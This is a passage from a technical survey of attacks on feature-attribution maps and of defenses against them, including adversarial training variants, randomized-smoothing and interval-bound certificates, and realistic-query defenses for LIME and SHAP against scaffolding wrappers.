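| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Movement of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 |
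| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 |

The three ordinary methods reduced the fooling rate to nearly zero, although their training never involved an attribution map. When the attacker had no target and tried only to move the map as far as possible, it moved by 0.33 without a defense and by about 0.02 with any of the three. It moved by 0.29 with RAR and 0.30 with X-PGD-AT, so those two hardly helped against that attack either.

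Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 points, and predictions remained fairly easy to attack. When the attacker tried to change the prediction while keeping the attribution map the same, accuracy fell to 35% for PGD-AT, 31% for TRADES and 38% for MART. A doctor using such a network could trust that nobody had changed the map much, but not that the diagnosis was correct. ATEX and CRC did much worse under the same attack, with accuracies below 3%.

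X-TRADES doesn't fit the general pattern. It was as robust as the ordinary methods against the square target, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher than TRADES's. When the attacker had no target, its maps changed (0.037) somewhat more than those of the ordinary methods, but still far less than the undefended network's.

### The training attack mattered more than the loss

The failures of X-PGD-AT, X-MART and RAR look like failures of attribution-specific training, but they depend on which attack the defender used during training. In the table above, these methods trained on the same kind of attack they later faced, one that preserves the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues also trained them on other attacks and then tested them against the same square:

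| Method | Trained on attacks that preserve the prediction and impose the square | Trained on attacks on the prediction only | Trained on attacks that change the prediction and impose the square | Clean accuracy in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-PGD-AT | 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 77.8% |
| X-TRADES | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| X-MART | 69.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| RAR | 98.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 82.1% |

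All four methods worked when the training attacks tried to change the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues report only that their search found no good settings for the three that failed when the attacks preserved it, but the loss functions may explain why. X-PGD-AT, X-MART and RAR compute the classification loss on the altered image, and an attack that preserves the prediction pushes that image towards its correct class. Training then uses images that are easier to classify than the originals, so the network does not learn to resist attacks on its predictions. X-TRADES computes the classification loss on the clean image instead.

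These results weaken the claim that ordinary adversarial training is superior. With suitable training attacks, the attribution-specific versions protected the maps about as well as the ordinary ones, and their clean accuracy was two to six points higher. However, their predictions were less robust. When the attacker tried to both change the prediction and impose the square, X-PGD-AT was 26% accurate, compared with 35% for PGD-AT. The extra clean accuracy may therefore just reflect weaker adversarial training.

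Ordinary training has a clearer advantage in training time. An epoch took 91 to 96 seconds with the ordinary methods and 589 to 612 seconds with RAR and the X versions, about six times as long. During training, attacks on the attribution map ran for 200 steps instead of 7, and every step had to compute the map and differentiate it. ATEX took 757 seconds per epoch and trained for 200 epochs, about 42 hours in total, compared with 15 minutes for the ten epochs of PGD-AT.

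### Attacks the defender did not expect

A defender can't know which map an attacker will try to impose. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore trained networks against a map with only the left half highlighted and attacked them with a map with only the right half highlighted, then did the reverse. The fooling rate was at most 1% for all four attribution-specific methods, whether or not the attacker's target matched the one used in training. This test is a little less reliable than the test with the square, because the seven annotators agreed less often about the left-half maps.

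Protection also carried over between most attack goals, with prediction-preserving attacks again the exception. Even X-TRADES, which resisted those attacks after training on them, then did badly against others. When the attacker changed the prediction and moved the map as far as possible, X-TRADES's accuracy fell to 3% and its map moved by 0.068. When it was trained instead on attacks that change the prediction, the figures were about 30% and 0.02. Ordinary adversarial training avoids the choice of which attack goal to train on, since the defender doesn't have to guess a target map.

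### How much the defense itself changes the maps

A defense can stabilise a map and still replace it with a different one. Hahnemann and colleagues measure this with what they call fidelity, the average difference between the original network's map and the defended network's map for the same clean image:

$$\mathrm{Fid}=\mathbb E_x\Big[d\big(h_0(x),h(x)\big)\Big]$$

Lower values mean the maps changed less. The measure exposes the constant-attribution loophole because a network that exploited it would usually produce maps very different from the original ones. Earlier studies of attribution-specific training compared maps only within one network, so they could not detect the loophole.

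Training changed the average clean map by 0.036 to 0.047 with the ordinary methods, 0.050 with ATEX and 0.108 with CRC. In the test with the square, the change from TRADES training (0.036) was almost three times as large as the change the attack could make afterwards (0.013). The Pearson correlation between the clean maps before and after training was 0.78 for TRADES and 0.34 for X-PGD-AT, which was trained on prediction-preserving attacks. X-PGD-AT's training had probably already shifted the clean maps towards the square, which may be why the attack on it had a fooling rate of 99.9% while moving the maps less than half as far as in the undefended network.

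Fidelity differs from faithfulness because a defended network computes something different from the original, so an accurate map of it should differ too. A low fidelity score could even mean that the map fails to reflect the change. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. On this test, Integrated Gradients maps were at least no worse after adversarial training. Their faithfulness score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette, and barely changed on Fashion-MNIST.

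### Other networks and other attribution methods

Hahnemann and colleagues tested one small architecture, one dataset and one attribution method, because the experiments took about 16,000 GPU hours. They expect the results to hold more widely but have not shown this. Some details of the comparison also favoured the ordinary methods. The X versions trained in batches of 1,000 images instead of 128, so the network's weights changed about an eighth as often per epoch. ATEX and CRC used settings from earlier work on other attribution methods.

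Grad-CAM may be unusually easy to protect by making the predictions robust. ResNet20 ends by averaging each feature map and passing the averages through a single linear layer, so the cells of a Grad-CAM map add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM discards the negative values. If an attacker can hardly change the score, they can hardly change this total either. A Grad-CAM map is therefore tied to the prediction more closely than a gradient map is, but the highlighted region can still move, since a map with cells of 3 and 1 has the same total as one with cells of 1 and 3.

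Ordinary adversarial training also helps with other attribution methods, though researchers disagree about whether attribution-specific training helps more. Wang and colleagues attacked the gradient-based maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found them considerably robust. Chen and colleagues, who proposed RAR, found that it consistently made Integrated Gradients maps more stable than ordinary adversarial training did. Ivankay and colleagues included ordinary adversarial training among their baselines. Their methods beat the best existing results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but only matched them on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Restricted ImageNet. Both teams designed their losses for Integrated Gradients, which may explain why RAR did better in its original form than in the Grad-CAM version.

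The benefit of ordinary adversarial training also depends on how stability is measured. Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to images and found that adversarial training made the gradient maps before and after more similar. But relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's output, got worse on all three datasets. Lower is better on this measure, and it rose from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. They interpret this as a hidden weakness of adversarial training. The increase could also come from the division, because adversarial training makes the output change less, and a smaller denominator raises the ratio even if the map changes no more than before.

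The proposed remedy is to blur the feature maps after the network's first block, both during adversarial training and afterwards. This brought the Fashion-MNIST figure back down to 11.8 but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (2.54). Adversarial training had already reduced accuracy on Imagenette from 96% to 71%, and the blurring lowered it to 67%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute that robust predictions and robust attributions go together. They added a term to ordinary adversarial training that either penalises or rewards changes in the attribution map under random noise. For a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 35% either way. They also measured the average distance between the attacked map and the attacker's target, counting a larger distance as greater robustness.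 It was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the penalty and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ with the reward.

However, the starting distances differed almost as much (3.6 and 19.0), so the attack closed 64% of the gap in one case and 60% in the other. Chen, Huang and colleagues observe that the reward concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, and such maps start out far from most targets. Their experiment therefore shows that training can change the shape of a map without affecting the robustness of predictions, but it provides little evidence about how easily an attacker can move the map. Ivankay and colleagues' AAT networks are a clearer counterexample, because their maps were stable although their predictions were easy to attack.

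### Why protecting predictions might protect attributions

Hahnemann and colleagues write that the reason for their result is unclear. One possibility is that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive overall. Consider a model with a single unit, $f(x)=H(w^\top x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. An input change of length $\|\delta\|$ can change the output by at most the first of these limits, and Bhusal and colleagues show that it can change the gradient map by at most the second:

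$$\max|H'|\,\|w\|\,\|\delta\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$$

Training a network to keep its predictions stable favors a smaller $\|w\|$. Halving $\|w\|$ halves the first limit and cuts the second to a quarter. The gradient also becomes half as long, so the map can move half as far as before relative to the gradient's length. The relation is looser in a deep network, because training can make the output insensitive at the training images while the gradient still changes direction sharply nearby.

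*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* offers a geometric account based on the decision boundary, which separates one predicted class from another. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. A ReLU network's boundary consists of many flat segments, and the gradient at an image may be perpendicular to a distant segment instead of a nearby one. Two almost identical images can therefore have gradients perpendicular to different segments. Adversarial training appears to produce smoother boundaries, whose segments face in similar directions, so the gradient varies less from one image to the next.

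The paper's first proposition makes part of this precise. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary, $n$ the vector perpendicular to the boundary there, and $g(x)$ the gradient map. If the map changes by at most λ per unit of distance around $x$, then

$$\|n-g(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

With λ = 2 and a boundary 0.1 away, the map differs from the perpendicular vector by at most 0.2. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* also compares the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point the search could find. The average difference was 59.9 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet it was 8.48 for the standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. These are absolute differences, so part of the reduction may come from shorter gradients. The proposition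 shows only that a stable map matches the boundary, so it cannot explain why robust predictions should make a map stable.

A third account concerns the features that a network uses. Standard networks rely partly on faint patterns that predict the class but that an attacker can easily alter. If adversarial training removes this reliance, the remaining features survive small changes, and so should the scores assigned to them. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks to have small gradients that point in the same direction as a given set of maps, and then attacked the predictions. These are the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 4 levels out of 255:

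| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Small gradients only | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Matching randomly shuffled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Matching a standard network's maps | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Matching an adversarially trained network's maps | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Small gradients account for much of the improvement, since even meaningless maps raised accuracy under attack to 29%. The content of the maps also mattered, but only when they came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues attribute the difference to the maps' interpretability, noting that smoothed maps worked better than raw gradients from the same network (46.6% against 39.9%). A simpler explanation is that the new network learned from the maps which features the robust one used. Either way, the experiment helps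 explain the AAT result, since AAT requires a map to stay the same under attack but doesn't limit the size of the gradient or steer the network towards features that are hard to alter.

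## Certified limits on how far an attribution can change

The evidence for every defense described so far comes from attacks already tried, so a better attack could overturn it. A certificate is a proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated size can move the attribution by more than a stated amount. For example, it might guarantee that no change shorter than 0.1 can push more than 20 of the 100 highest-scored pixels out of the top 100. The proof covers every altered image within that distance, so the limit also holds against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

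Each certificate covers only one kind of attribution map, so a certificate for a smoothed map does not protect the plain gradient map. It covers only changes up to a fixed distance, called the radius. It also holds only if the network the defender analysed is the one that makes the decisions.

Most certificates measure an attack by its Euclidean length (ℓ2), the square root of the summed squares of the changes to pixel values. Most published attacks instead limit the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞), often to 8 grey levels out of 255. For large images, how strong a certificate appears depends heavily on which measure is used.

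### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing can produce guarantees for networks of any size. Suppose the question is whether a particular pixel belongs to the top 10% of an attribution map. A tiny change to the image may flip the answer, so the defender takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
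2. Compute the map for each copy and check whether the pixel is in the top 10%.
3. Adopt the majority's answer.

Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ. The noisy copies then form the same cloud as before, moved by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost entirely, and the network gives any copy in the overlap the same answer whichever image it came from. The vote can therefore change only a little, however erratic the network is.

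Let $p$ be the share of yes answers for the original image and $p'$ the share for the altered one. Then

$$p'\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The right-hand side is the result for the worst possible network, whose yes answers all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. If 90% of the copies vote yes, σ is 0.25 and the attack has length 0.1, at least 81% still vote yes afterwards. The majority is safe up to a length of 0.32.

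Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this limit for image classifiers in 2019. In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. The defender sets this probability in advance.

### A guaranteed overlap of the top features

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended the argument from votes to any scores between 0 and 1. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest score in the averaged map and ρ the length of the attack. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ if

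$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ \ge\ \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

The factor of 2 appears because an attacker may lower one score while raising another. To see where $2K-i$ comes from, take $K=10$ and $i=8$, and suppose only seven of the top ten pixels stayed in the top ten. Three other pixels would have to enter, so at least one must have started in 13th place or lower. It would have to overtake a pixel that started in eighth place or higher, which is impossible if the eighth score is certain to stay above the twelfth. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and an eighth score of 0.70, the condition holds if the twelfth score is at most 0.59.

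Levine and colleagues first applied this to SmoothGrad, which had been an uncertified defense, after rescaling each gradient map so that its largest value was 1. The guarantees were worthless because, with the usual 50 noisy copies, the allowance for sampling error is 0.395 per score, so two scores between 0 and 1 would have to differ by at least 0.79 to support any guarantee. Using 8,192 copies reduced the allowance to 0.031, but the guarantees were still unsatisfactory.

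Sparsified SmoothGrad gives a score of 1 to a chosen share of the highest-scored pixels in each noisy copy and 0 to the rest, then averages across copies, so a pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it scored 1. This gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for attacks of length 0.03. A variant that keeps intermediate values worked almost as well if it clipped the top 1% of pixels to 1. Without clipping, its guarantees were nearly worthless too. A few extreme pixels therefore probably caused the weak guarantees, since they set the scale and push all the other scores towards zero.

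In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for a tighter limit using a tool from privacy research. Their method ranks the pixels in each noisy copy of an image, gives each pixel points based on its rank, and averages those points across the copies. If the points add up to 1, a pixel's final score is the probability of picking it by drawing a random noisy copy and then drawing a pixel from that copy, with odds that depend on rank. The image affects the pick only through the noisy copy, so the probabilities for two images cannot differ more than the distributions of their noisy copies do.

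Both differences can be measured with Rényi divergence, which quantifies how different two probability distributions are. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and images a distance $L$ apart, the divergence is $\alpha L^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The defender can choose the parameter $\alpha \geq 1$ that gives the best limit. If three pixels have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attacker who wants to remove the first from the top rank must at least make the first two scores equal. This requires a divergence of 0.026 when $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the attacker must change the image by a distance of at least $0.23\sigma$.

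Liu and colleagues present their bound for ℓ∞ attacks as much tighter than Levine and colleagues', but its proof has a gap. On photographs from VOC2007, with σ = 0.1, they report a guaranteed overlap of 51% when every pixel value may change by 0.03. The proof calculates the divergence for noise on a single number and applies the result to a whole image, although the small differences in each of the image's values add up. If the noise were normal and the image had 224 by 224 pixels in colour, the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images would be 116 standard deviations apart and would have practically no overlap. The 51% guarantee is therefore unproven, although the ℓ2 version of the theorem does not have this problem.

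In tests, the top pixels of Liu and colleagues' map before and after an attack overlapped about 10% more than those of Sparsified SmoothGrad. With only 15 noisy copies, the overlap was 61% for their map and 48% for Sparsified SmoothGrad. However, they designed the attack for the plain gradient, so these figures measure robustness to an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

### A limit on the angle between two maps

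Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, aim to guarantee a minimum cosine similarity. They draw the noisy copies evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. When an attacker moves the image, the ball moves with it, and only copies outside the overlap of the two balls can change the average. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball, $V_U$ the volume that lies in exactly one of the two, and $M$ the greatest length any single map can have. The averaged map $h$ can then shift by at most $MV_U/V_S$, from which Wang and Kong derive

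$$\cos\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\ \ge\ \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}$$

For ImageNet, the formula gives lower limits on cosine similarity between 0.17 and 0.30. Even if correct, these would be weak guarantees, because they allow the map to turn by 72 degrees or more. In the five-feature credit example, the attack scrambled the ranking even though the cosine similarity was still 0.79.

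The formula also appears to set the minimum cosine too high, since it assumes that the most damaging shift is at right angles to the map. For the map (1, 0) and a largest possible shift of 0.8, a shift at right angles produces (1, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the original map. The equally long shift (−0.64, 0.48) produces (0.36, 0.48), with a cosine of only 0.6. If the largest possible shift is longer than the map, it could reverse the map, so the argument places no limit on the change in direction. This happens whenever the formula gives less than 0.71, as it does for every limit that Wang and Kong list for MNIST and ImageNet.

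A larger ball should help, but the balls used on ImageNet were far too small. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 have almost no volume in common when an attack of length 0.5 separates their centers. The radius would have to be about 144 for them to share half their volume.

None of the 200,000 attacked MNIST images per setting broke the published limit, but this does not prove that the limit holds. Uniform smoothing is better regarded as an empirical defense. When Wang and Kong directly attacked the smoothed maps of a standard CIFAR-10 network, smoothing raised Kendall's τ for Integrated Gradients from 0.17 to 0.38. It did not consistently help networks already trained adversarially.

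### Certifying one pixel at a time

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately, because a guaranteed overlap of 80% does not identify which pixels are safe from change. In each noisy copy of the image, a pixel is labelled 1 if it is in the top K% of the attribution map and 0 otherwise. If a pixel gets the same label in more than a share τ of the copies, it is certified for that label. The remaining pixels are left uncertified and shown in grey. Like MeTFA, this approach works with any attribution method.

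The certified radius follows from the limit on the vote. A share of τ stays above one half as long as the attack is shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Within this radius, no attack can move a certified pixel into or out of the top K%. Near the edge of the radius, the pixel's share of the vote may have fallen to just over half, so a second run on the altered image could mark it grey.

Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image, τ = 0.75 and a 0.1% risk of error. Considered alone, a pixel needs at least 89 votes to pass, because 75 could easily be luck. If the 0.1% risk is to cover all 50,176 pixels of the map together, the simplest correction raises the minimum to 96. With τ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would win all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, which is above the 0.1% limit. This probably explains why certification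 rates dropped to zero for all methods at that setting.

They tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The methods fall into three families:

- **Backpropagation:** the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, and LRP.
- **Activation maps:** CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
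- **Masking:** RISE, and Occlusion, which slides a patch across the image.

For maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The other backpropagation methods had almost none. Most methods did better with coarser maps computed at the network's last spatial layer. On the vision transformer, the activation methods did poorly at that layer, while RISE still did well. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP or CAM on the transformer.

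A high share of certified pixels does not make a map useful. A second test arranged four images of different classes in a square and counted how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the correct quarter. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates, but their localisation was no better than chance. Their maps were nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and in the example squares every pixel was certified as unimportant. The constant-attribution loophole therefore also applies to certified maps, since a nearly constant map can be proved stable.

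The certification rate has a related flaw when K is small. If a method scatters its top 5% of pixels at random in every noisy copy, each pixel falls outside the top 5% in about 95% of the copies, so with enough copies the whole map would be certified as unimportant. The share of pixels certified as important is therefore more informative.

RISE and LRP also did well on the localisation test. When K was 10%, nearly all the pixels certified as important fell in the correct quarter. Deleting these pixels from an ordinary image made the classifier's confidence drop faster than for any other input-layer method. The results come from 100 images that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence, so maps for harder images may be less stable.

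Certifying a RISE explanation takes a lot of computation. Each RISE map uses 6,000 masked images, so certifying one explanation with 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 evaluations of the network.

### How small the certified radius is

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of length 0.17 evenly over them, each value changes by 0.17 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.00043. This is about a ninth of one grey level, so rounding removes it when software saves the image in the usual 256 levels. The attacker could instead apply the whole change to a single value and shift it by 43 levels.

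| Change to a 224-by-224 colour image | Euclidean length | Grey levels per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues' test | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Anani and colleagues' default | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Anani and colleagues' largest radius | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Common attack limit of 8/255 | 12.2 | 8 |

An attack at the common limit can therefore move the image about 72 times the certified radius of 0.17. Even the smallest attack in Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, at two grey levels per value, can move it a distance of 3, or 18 times that radius.

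More noise would enlarge the radius, but covering a length of 12.2 with τ = 0.75 would require σ = 18, on a scale where the range from black to white is 1. Even with τ = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5, enough noise to hide the image. Certificates based on other kinds of noise can have the same problem. Wang and Kong point out that an earlier smoothing certificate for ℓ∞ attacks also shrinks as images get larger.

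For ImageNet-sized images, the certificates cover only faint perturbations and small local edits. The attacks researchers normally use to test defenses fall far outside that range, so the smoothed maps' only protection against them is the empirical kind described earlier.

### Limits computed from the network

A defender who knows the weights can instead calculate how far the gradient can move. Levine and colleagues mention an early example from 2019, in which Lee and colleagues calculate how far an image is from the edge of its linear piece in a ReLU network. The gradient map cannot change within that distance.

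*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) computes lower and upper bounds on each component of the gradient. The method replaces every input value with an interval and carries the intervals forwards through the network to the output, then backwards to the gradient. For example, a single ReLU unit with input $2x_1-x_2$ and an output weight of 3 has the gradient (6, −3) at the point (1, 0.5). If both inputs may change by up to 0.1, the unit's input lies between 1.2 and 1.8, so the unit stays active and the gradient cannot change. If they may change by up to 0.6, the unit's input lies between −0.3 and 3.3. The ReLU's slope may then be 0 or 1, so the bounds are 0 to 6 for the first component and −3 to 0 for the second.

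To rule out a targeted attack, the defender finds the point in the box closest to the attacker's target. If the target were the map (0, 5), the closest point would be (0, 0). To rule out an untargeted attack, the defender checks the corner farthest from the original map. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes, but the box is usually larger than the set of maps an attacker can reach, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

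Wicker and colleagues therefore also train the network to have small boxes, by adding the total width of the box to the loss. They tested credit and income data, handwritten digits and small medical images, with these results for the training's effect on accuracy:

| Data | Loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Income and credit records | none |
| Handwritten digits | 2% for each 0.01 added to the interval used in training |
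| Chest X-rays | 3% |
| Skin conditions | 5% |
| Blood cells | 20% |

For the blood cells, the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%. The medical certificates allowed every pixel value to change by 0.025, or about 6 grey levels, which is close to the usual attack limit. That is a far larger change per value than smoothing covers, but the images had only 28 by 28 pixels. The guarantee was also weaker, because it ruled out only maps resembling one of 20 chosen targets, each a small square near a corner, rather than every large change.

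The method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, two standard components of image classifiers, and its boxes are too loose for networks as large as VGG-16. However, failing to certify a network does not show that it is weak. Wicker and colleagues could not certify the standard X-ray network, but it resisted the attacks they tried.

Training for certified predictions only partly substitutes for training on the explanation. On the chest X-rays, it also made the boxes much narrower than standard training did, but they were still about a hundred times as wide as those of a network trained for certified explanations.

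Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, get usable numbers for larger networks by settling for an approximation. They measure how fast the attribution $g$ changes at the image itself and assume that it keeps changing at the same rate nearby:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the length of the attack and $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of $g$'s derivatives, which is the rate of change in the most sensitive direction. For gradient maps, this matrix is the Hessian. The limit is much tighter than the weight-based Hessian bound because it uses the derivatives at only one point, but it can fail if they change nearby. For example, if an attribution with one feature follows $x+10x^2$, its rate of change at 0 is 1, so the limit for an attack of length 0.1 is 0.1, but moving from 0 to 0.1 changes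 the attribution by 0.2.

In tests with ℓ2 attacks, up to 6.2% of the attacked maps moved further than the formula's limit. The attack was a standard one designed to change predictions, so an attack designed to change the map might well have exceeded the limit more often. Wang and Kong then multiplied the limit by a correction factor, which they found by taking one full step in the most sensitive direction and measuring the actual change. No attacked map exceeded the corrected limit, but it is not proven for other directions because they measured only one. For ℓ∞ attacks, they used a looser formula, and no attack exceeded its limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit for an adversarially trained network was a 45-degree turn, and the attacks turned its maps by 27 degrees on average.

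Their 2024 paper describes the 2023 limit as approximate and as intractable to compute for large images on modern networks. The limit is a useful estimate of how sensitive a map is, but it does not meet the definition of a certificate.

### Guarantees about the prediction instead of the map

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the word stability for a different property. They keep the image and its attribution fixed, show the model only the highest-scored features, and check whether its prediction stays the same when some of the hidden features are revealed. In one example, the features that LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to coral reef.

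An explanation has hard stability with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ features to it never changes the prediction. Soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Jin and colleagues estimate this share by trying additions at random. About 740 trials give an estimate within 5 percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. The procedure works for any model and any attribution method.

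The same trials cannot establish hard stability. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, the defender can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49 of them. There are then 529,544 ways to add up to three patches, so more than 26,000 additions could still change the prediction, and an adversary needs to find only one of them.

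An earlier method, MuS, proves hard stability by hiding features at random and averaging the model's predictions, but its guarantees are small. If each feature has a one-in-four chance of remaining visible, MuS can certify stability for at most two added features, and the averaged classifier is noticeably less accurate. Hiding fewer features, so that at least half remain visible, generally raised soft stability with little loss of accuracy.

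On image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than gradient-based ones. This is evidence that the selected features are sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the explanations resist input manipulation. An attacker who alters the image gets a new attribution, whose selected features may be just as sufficient as the old ones.

### Limits for explanations that remove features

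LIME, SHAP, RISE and Occlusion all compute attributions by combining the model's outputs when different features are removed. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) show that this makes it easier to bound how far these attributions can change than it is for gradient maps. Bounding a gradient map requires a limit on the model's curvature, but for removal-based methods it is enough to limit how fast the output changes with the input.

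Let $L$ be the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the explainer fills in removed features with fixed values, or with values drawn from the data independently of the remaining features, the output with any set of features removed also changes by at most $L$ per unit. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so an attack of length $\varepsilon$ can change it by at most $2L\varepsilon$. For a credit model with $L=0.4$ and an attack of length 0.05, no Shapley value can change by more than 0.04. However, $L$ is often intractable to compute for a deep network, as Jin and colleagues note, and a guaranteed upper bound on $L$ may be far too high to be useful.

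The limit weakens if the explainer fills in missing values realistically, by drawing them from cases that match the remaining features. A small change to the applicant's income then also changes which debts and postcodes are realistic. Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the missing features changes. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, $M$ is about 1.5. With $B=1$, the constant for the credit model rises from 0.4 to about 3.5.

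Realistic values have the opposite effect when the threat is a dishonest model. None of the certificates for input changes would expose a deceptive wrapper. If the wrapper detects masked images and gives them all the same harmless outputs, the resulting RISE map is false but very stable, so it could be certified. Wicker and colleagues' intervals can also cover changes to the weights, but in their medical tests they covered changes of only up to 2.5% of each weight, and the paper acknowledges that there is always some network outside that range that corrupts the gradient.

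Lin and colleagues' result for model changes makes the role of realistic queries precise. Let $f$ and $f'$ be two models that differ by at most $D$ on realistic inputs, and let $Q$ be the share of the explainer's filled-in inputs that are realistic. With the features outside a set $S$ removed, their outputs satisfy

$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)|\ \le\ D\,Q+2B\,(1-Q)$$

Suppose $f$ is a biased model and $f'$ is the same model inside a wrapper. They agree on every real applicant, so $D=0$. If 30% of the explainer's queries are realistic and $B=1$, the limit is 1.4, which allows the two probabilities to differ completely. If 99% are realistic, the limit is 0.02. If all of them are, the two models must receive identical attributions. Lin and colleagues assume that the explainer can draw from the exact distribution of the missing values, but in practice it has to estimate that distribution from data.

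## Making LIME and SHAP query realistic data

Scaffolding depends on a detector inside the wrapper that distinguishes an explainer's queries from real cases. If the queries looked like real cases, the wrapper would have to treat both the same way, and the explainer would receive the real model's outputs.

Realistic queries also make the attack less useful to the model's owner, because the detector confuses queries with real cases more often. If it mistakes a query for a real case, the explainer gets a biased answer. If it mistakes a real applicant for a query, that applicant gets the harmless model's decision, and the owner discriminates less than intended.

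Most tests of this defense reuse three data sets from Slack and colleagues' original work on scaffolding:

- **COMPAS:** 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with race as the sensitive feature.
- **German Credit:** 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature.
- **Communities and Crime:** 1,994 US communities with about 100 features, of which the white share of the population is the sensitive one.

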